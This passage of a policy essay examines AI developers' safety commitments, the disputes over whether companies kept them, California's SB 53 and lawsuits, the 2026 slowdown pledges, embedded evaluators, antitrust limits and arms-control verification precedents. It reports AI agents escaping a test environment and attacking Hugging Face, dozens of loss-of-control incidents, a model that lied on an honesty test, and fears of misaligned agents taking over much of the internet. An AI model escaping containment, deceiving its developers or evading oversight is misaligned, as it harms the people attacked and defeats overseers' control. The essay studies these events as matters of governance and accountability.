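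A fixed standard would remove the need to judge rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that fixed standards are consistent and clear, but warns that they could hold back developers whose rivals use weaker safeguards. Even without a fixed standard, the law may limit how far a company can weaken its safeguards to match a rival's. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company which recognises a risk, protects against it and later weakens the protection because of a competitor will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions alone, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

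## Public accusations that AI companies broke their promises

Since 2025, critics have repeatedly accused AI companies of breaking their published safety promises. If such accusations lead companies in general to weaken their commitments, we would expect rivals to cite them as reasons for weakening their own, and competitor clauses give some companies a formal way to do so. Four disputes, two over a voluntary international pledge and two in California, show who makes these accusations and how companies respond.

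### Google and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they mainly pledged to maintain and follow safety frameworks, with risk thresholds that trigger specific protections. They also promised "public transparency" about how they did this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. The text set no deadline for reporting on an individual model and named nobody to hear complaints.

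In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, saying the release was "experimental". A short model card (a developer's summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results) followed in mid-April, and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

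Both sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether an "experimental" model that the public could already use counted as deployed, and whether a report published weeks later came soon enough. No one had the authority to decide what the pledge meant, and Google faced bad publicity but no penalty.

A similar argument followed in February 2026. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that an updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher then suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new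 model all along, though only Google knew which model it used.

Outsiders often have too little evidence to judge whether a company has kept a voluntary pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on promises made to the United States government from 2023 onwards. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public documentation, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero.

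### Rival researchers and Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. It had not finished the framework when it released its Grok 4 model in July, again without a safety report.

This time some of the accusers worked for competitors. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they at least tested for dangers and wrote down what they found. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The results were not public, so readers could not check his claim.

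In August xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a fuller framework. The criticism may have sped up their release, although xAI was already due to publish the framework. In the framework, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that one week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do. The precise limit made the problem easy to spot, but xAI still decided which models it covered.

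Barak and Marks wanted xAI to do more, and neither suggested that his own company should do less. They were not announcing their employers' policy, and OpenAI did not announce that it was using its competitor clause in response to Grok 4.

### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks in public transparency reports and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

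The state therefore has to show that the company broke a rule it wrote, rather than decide how safe a model must be. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, so a company that breaks its framework and says otherwise may commit a second violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to check what they claim. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be as it carries out the law.

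Under SB 53, a court can now decide whether a company broke its promise, a question the Seoul commitments left open. As under other statutes, one company's breach does not release its competitors from their own obligations.

### The Midas Project's charges against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under the new law came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog that published Gallagher's article. It concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The safety report released with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the watchdog argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides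 what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time for models used inside the company.

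The second accusation, in September, rested on a more specific promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. The framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier required particular protections. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

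OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the same models and rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so those results could not replace the missing tier.

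Anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier, so this charge is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the catastrophic risk assessment. A court would have to decide whether the reports on the Preparedness Framework met that requirement. The Midas Project cannot impose penalties, and no court had ruled on either of its charges when California sued OpenAI in November.

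### Why a company might promise less

The September charge was possible only because OpenAI had written down four categories and three tiers. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release without tiers as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers separately. Had OpenAI promised only to "consider severe risks as appropriate", the same safety reports probably would not have violated the framework. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to replace numbers and fixed steps with general language. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

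Anthropic's conduct fits this incentive. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding protections to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments, which is plausible, but having two documents does not prove the motive. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for regulators, and it covered loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework did not.

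The fines alone are too small to explain much. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so even $12 million in fines would be less than 0.002 per cent of it. A finding that the company broke the law would probably do more damage, by discouraging customers and helping others sue.

Gallagher doubts that independent audits would solve the problem, because a company that had promised little would easily pass. The article suggests borrowing from financial accounting, in which a specialist private board writes the standards and a public regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best precautions. A short list of required items for every framework might satisfy both Gallagher and Ball, and it would stop companies from escaping liability by leaving those items out.

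In August 2026, OpenAI itself urged California to toughen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request put it at less of a disadvantage than a unilateral promise would have.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked another company. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

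The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it covers more than the framework that a company files to satisfy SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Under this theory, a company can be liable for a blog post about safety that deceives customers, even if it never called the post a commitment.

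Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Critics who relied on published documents could not have known about the rest. Bonta's office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that it answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

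OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That complaint may be fair, but it would not ordinarily excuse a violation.

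The state is asking for a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would start at about $265,000 if the court counted only the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, and would be $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The allegations are unproven and are before the San Francisco Superior Court.

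A few days earlier, four advocacy groups, none of them an AI developer, had sued under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI.

### What the AI Safety Index found

These disputes concern particular releases and statements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers the industry more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the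 indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, with some citing conditions that depended on competitors. One reviewer said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

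A company can weaken a pledge without breaking it by changing the text before the old rule applies. The index measures this kind of retreat, but its grades also reflect many other things. Anthropic received the highest mark for safety frameworks, a B-, although in February of that year it had dropped its promise to pause. The institute acknowledges that it could not independently verify what companies reported. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long advocated strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which involve judgement, than for the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check by comparing versions of a policy.

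### Whether companies blame a rival's breach

No company in these disputes publicly gave a rival's alleged breach as its reason for weakening a promise. The accusers were mostly outsiders: parliamentarians, campaigners, a watchdog and a state government. The researchers who criticised xAI worked for competitors, but those competitors did not lower their own standards in response. Anthropic cited only competition in general when it ended its promise to pause.

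Accusations may still have an indirect effect, because each apparent breach that goes unpunished makes it more reasonable to expect, as Anthropic did, that other developers will not hold back. This is an inference, since no company has said that the Gemini or Grok disputes changed its policy. Companies also have good reasons not to say so, because accusing a named rival requires evidence and invites a counter-accusation, while a general claim that competitors are racing ahead needs little proof.

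## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow. Pressure had been building since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

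Anthropic later made a few specific promises about its own conduct. The other companies mostly expressed support for a slowdown or promised better oversight that would not change how fast they developed AI.

### From Amodei's essay to the White House

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also worried that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

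The plan's only binding part was Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its offices, systems and staff, whatever its rivals did. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This required the other companies' cooperation, as well as government support because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The last part, coordination with authoritarian governments, required those governments' cooperation. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, and the plan did not restore it.

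Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support within hours. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, apparently referring to the evaluators. But endorsing a slowdown does not commit a company to a date or a limit. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported slowing some training to improve safety. Those decisions applied to particular runs and did not oblige either company to slow training again.

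The companies made their first joint promise on 29 September, when six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

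1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

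A company could satisfy all four layers and still train new models as fast as its computers allowed. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and names no penalty or enforcement body. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. As with other joint pledges, a signatory that doubts another's auditor can only complain, either in public or at the regular meetings on safety standards that the companies agreed to hold. But the four layers do not depend on what rivals do, so one company's failure would not release the others.

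The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which moved the emphasis from agreement among companies to legislation. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for such a law, would adopt a 14-day waiting period before using new models in some of its research and had delayed the main training run of its next model.

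### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest institutions.

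The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026) reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models, although Anthropic can approve sharing architectural details when they matter for a risk. Because evaluators also work with other companies, the six must not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

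Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards. It can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR may state publicly how much access it actually received.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much redaction can matter. It came out under older terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing, but readers had to take much of the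 reasoning on trust. The narrower October terms may not change this much, because details that would help a competitor are often confidential intellectual property too.

METR has nevertheless contradicted its host, Anthropic. In a review it had agreed to write before the new terms, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had the right to block the review but did not.

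Funding for evaluators is less settled. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. In the long run it wants governments or a pooled fund to pay, but neither arrangement exists, so Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. Anthropic has also discussed trials with METR and other nonprofits, which the nonprofits would fund themselves. METR can afford some of this, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised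 a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

No law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no because METR was too small, some of its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had granted. Gyges wrote this in September, and Anthropic gave up its veto over publication a month later, but the objection about revocation still stands. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could stop cooperating when the contract allowed it, though doing so would be publicly embarrassing.

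OpenAI does not appear to have delivered a matching arrangement. By early December it had not publicly announced a team of outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. The accord commits OpenAI to an external auditor or evaluator, but an auditor who visits once a year would meet that requirement.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A company that finishes a more capable model can immediately use it to write training code and run experiments, which helps it build the next model sooner. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In the meantime, it can still test the model and use it for other work. Amodei called the wait an experiment. He proposed a legal minimum for all companies of perhaps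 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

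Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions. They suggest that the wait, though less dramatic than the pretraining postponement,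 could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it.

Lifland welcomed the wait as practice but wanted a pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was much harsher. Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can control, and each wait delays the next generation by a full 14 days, humanity gains 84 days. Häggström also objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors would do the same. Häggström argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

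Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also expects good practices to spread as recruits and customers reward them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also pulls its rivals into a race to superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the leader's standards are still inadequate. Whether other companies admit embedded evaluators will be an early test of Amodei's theory. So far, only Anthropic is known to have admitted them on these terms.

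### What a rival could dispute

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and releases another model in May that is much better than anyone expected. OpenAI suspects that Anthropic immediately used the March model to help develop the May one. From outside, OpenAI can see the two release dates and perhaps some published test scores, but these don't show what the March model did in its first two weeks. Anthropic's internal usage records would show this, and embedded evaluators could examine them.

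Even with the records open, the two companies could argue about the wording. Developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so the 14 days might start on any of several dates. "Advances the frontier" could mean improving on Anthropic's own best model or on the best model from any company. If an engineer used the March model on day five to repair software that both safety and capabilities researchers rely on, Anthropic could call this maintenance and OpenAI could call it a violation. Because only Anthropic made the promise, a rival could do little about a suspected breach except cite it as an excuse not to adopt its own wait.

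The pretraining delay raises a different problem, since it can only be measured against a schedule that outsiders have never seen. A sceptical competitor might say that the chips had arrived late or that the original date was never realistic. Evaluators could compare internal plans from before and after the decision. But plans for future training runs are among the things a company least wants competitors to see, so METR might have to publish its verdict without the plans that support it.

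METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about Anthropic's stated early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold at the time, although both organisations thought the risk of catastrophe was low. They reached different views after METR had seen extensive private data.

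A joint limit on the speed of progress would be even harder to police. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If companies had agreed to stay below 1.5 times the old rate, this evidence would suggest a breach but not rule out compliance. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying commitments for this sort of reason. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A waiting period is easier to check than a promise to keep risk low because it can be checked against dates and records.

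### When slowing down together is illegal

American companies cannot simply negotiate these definitions among themselves, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations. A court can infer such an agreement from what the companies said and did, even if they never wrote it down. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

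A company may legally slow down on its own, and usually may do so after watching a rival slow down. Conditional promises are riskier, because "We will wait 60 days if you do" resembles an offer and "we will do the same" resembles an acceptance. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing development amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The companies can reply that favouring a slowdown is not the same as agreeing on one. The vagueness of their statements supports that reply, though it also makes the statements almost useless as commitments.

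Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe work. Encouragement from the White House does not provide immunity by itself either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the court held that tacit approval by government officials would not have made the scheme lawful. The accord's signatories can meet to compare safety tests, and courts would probably weigh the benefits of doing so against the harm to competition. But the signatories would take a serious risk if they used the same meetings to agree on when each would train its next model.

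*Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI proposal that predates these pledges, describes a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability tells the others, and they pause related work too. In its four versions, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause, agree to follow the results of a shared auditor, or are required by law to pause. The two versions that rest on an agreement are the most exposed to an antitrust claim, but they are also more likely to hold than a voluntary pause because each company knows what the others have agreed to do. Cartels and arms control treaties both need a way to detect cheating and a response that makes it unprofitable, so the features that make a pact to slow AI work would also make it look suspicious.

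Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. The case for a waiver is that companies that risk triple damages will avoid even useful conversations. It could specify the permitted subjects and require an official to attend. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

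Companies could use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. They might agree to delay expensive safeguards, for example, or write standards that only the largest developers could afford to meet. The Justice Department made a similar accusation in 1969, when it said the big American carmakers had used a joint programme on pollution controls to hold back the equipment it was supposed to develop. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

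Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, but it could not legalise a joint limit on the pace of development or stop customers from suing. A statute that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid these problems, because each company would be obeying the law and none would need its rivals' agreement. It would also let a regulator inspect the usage records when one company accused another of starting early.

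## The ABM Treaty and SALT II: private talks and public charges

Governments can agree to slow a race without breaking antitrust law, but accusations of cheating threaten their agreements too. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two accords after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. SALT II, which set broader limits on offensive weapons, followed in 1979. The ABM Treaty survived a violation that Soviet leaders eventually admitted, but the United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986 over alleged violations that the Soviets denied.

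### What each side promised

A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore banned nationwide defences. It allowed each side two defended areas, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles.

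Each side relied only on national technical means to monitor the other. Both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to handle disputes, and it became a model for the commissions of later arms treaties. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commission had no neutral members and could not issue rulings, so it could settle a complaint only if both governments were satisfied. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

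Two Americans who had held the post, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, described its work at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Buchheim said the Soviet side would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room, but "they do not take well to it out in the street". Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared that the agreements were collapsing. He added that the privacy rule did not bind the governments themselves, and that either could publish.

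### Complaints that the commission settled

The most serious American complaint of the 1970s concerned the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could acquire a nationwide missile defence by upgrading its air defences, without openly building one. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards a test range.

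The radar might have been helping to develop a missile defence, or only measuring the missiles' flight. In April 1972, the United States had said that it would not object to radars used for range safety or instrumentation. When it raised the matter in early 1975, the Soviet side denied any forbidden testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit instrumentation. The activity stopped shortly afterwards. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, records that the two governments also worked out agreed statements to clarify disputed terms, including "testing in ABM mode".

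The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. Since 1962, the crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, and between four and twelve stood over silos at any time. Soviet officials called this deliberate concealment, since satellites could not see the work underneath. The Americans denied any intent to conceal, but in early 1977 they cut the size of the shelters by almost half. When the Soviet side objected that the smaller ones still blocked its view, the United States stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then recorded a common rule against shelters that impeded verification. Graybeal thought the complaint about the shelters was the only legitimate one the Soviet side had made.

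In another case, the Soviet Union admitted missing a deadline before the Americans could complain. It could add missiles on submarines beyond a total of 740 if it dismantled as many older launchers, and the commission had set a four-month deadline for dismantling them. By early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had. The State Department later wrote that the Soviet Union kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that it did not finish until October. Graybeal, who called this the only Soviet violation he knew of, told the senators only that the work had "eventually" returned to schedule.

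Both witnesses were defending an institution they had led, at a time when the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. But their examples are specific, and both the United States and the Soviet Union made concessions. In each case the accused government could change what it was doing without giving up much, and in the radar and shelter disputes it could do so without admitting a violation.

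Some complaints were mainly replies to other complaints. The Soviet side asked about 177 American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, although the United States had deactivated them by 1966 and sold some of the sites. Graybeal suspected that the Soviets wanted to "keep the scorecard even".

Politics affected the talks somewhat even in this period. In a March 1975 White House conversation, the record of which is in the Ford Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Senator Henry Jackson was using ambiguities in the first SALT accords to build a case against the next one. Press reports of Soviet cheating also appeared before the commission took up the charges, and the Soviet side complained about them. The American government mostly argued at the time that the charges were exaggerated, but in the 1980s it became the chief public accuser.

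### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, American analysts studying satellite images found a huge radar under construction at Abalakovo, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Radars on the periphery could detect approaching warheads but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior. Large radars also take years to build, so a ban on inland ones would give each side early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

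If the radar was meant for early warning, it broke both parts of the rule. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the CIA has since partly declassified, put the nearest border about 760 kilometres to the south. The radar faced away from that border, north-east across Siberia.

Soviet officials said that the radar would track objects in space, which the two sides had agreed to permit. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose, and the analysts looked for signs of that purpose in its design. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of four other Soviet radars that the analysts had identified as early-warning stations. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences leaned at 25 degrees, and older satellite-tracking stations combined antennas at several angles up to 80 degrees. The evidence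 counted against both the Soviet explanation and the suspicion that the radar was built to direct interceptors.

Russian sources later supported the analysts' reading. Podvig (2002) writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Soviet government approved the station in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its warning network. The station would have closed a gap to the north-east. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts to explain the location. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no supporting infrastructure. After considerable debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site. Soviet planners therefore seem to have broken the treaty to save money and trouble, rather than to prepare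 for a nationwide defence.

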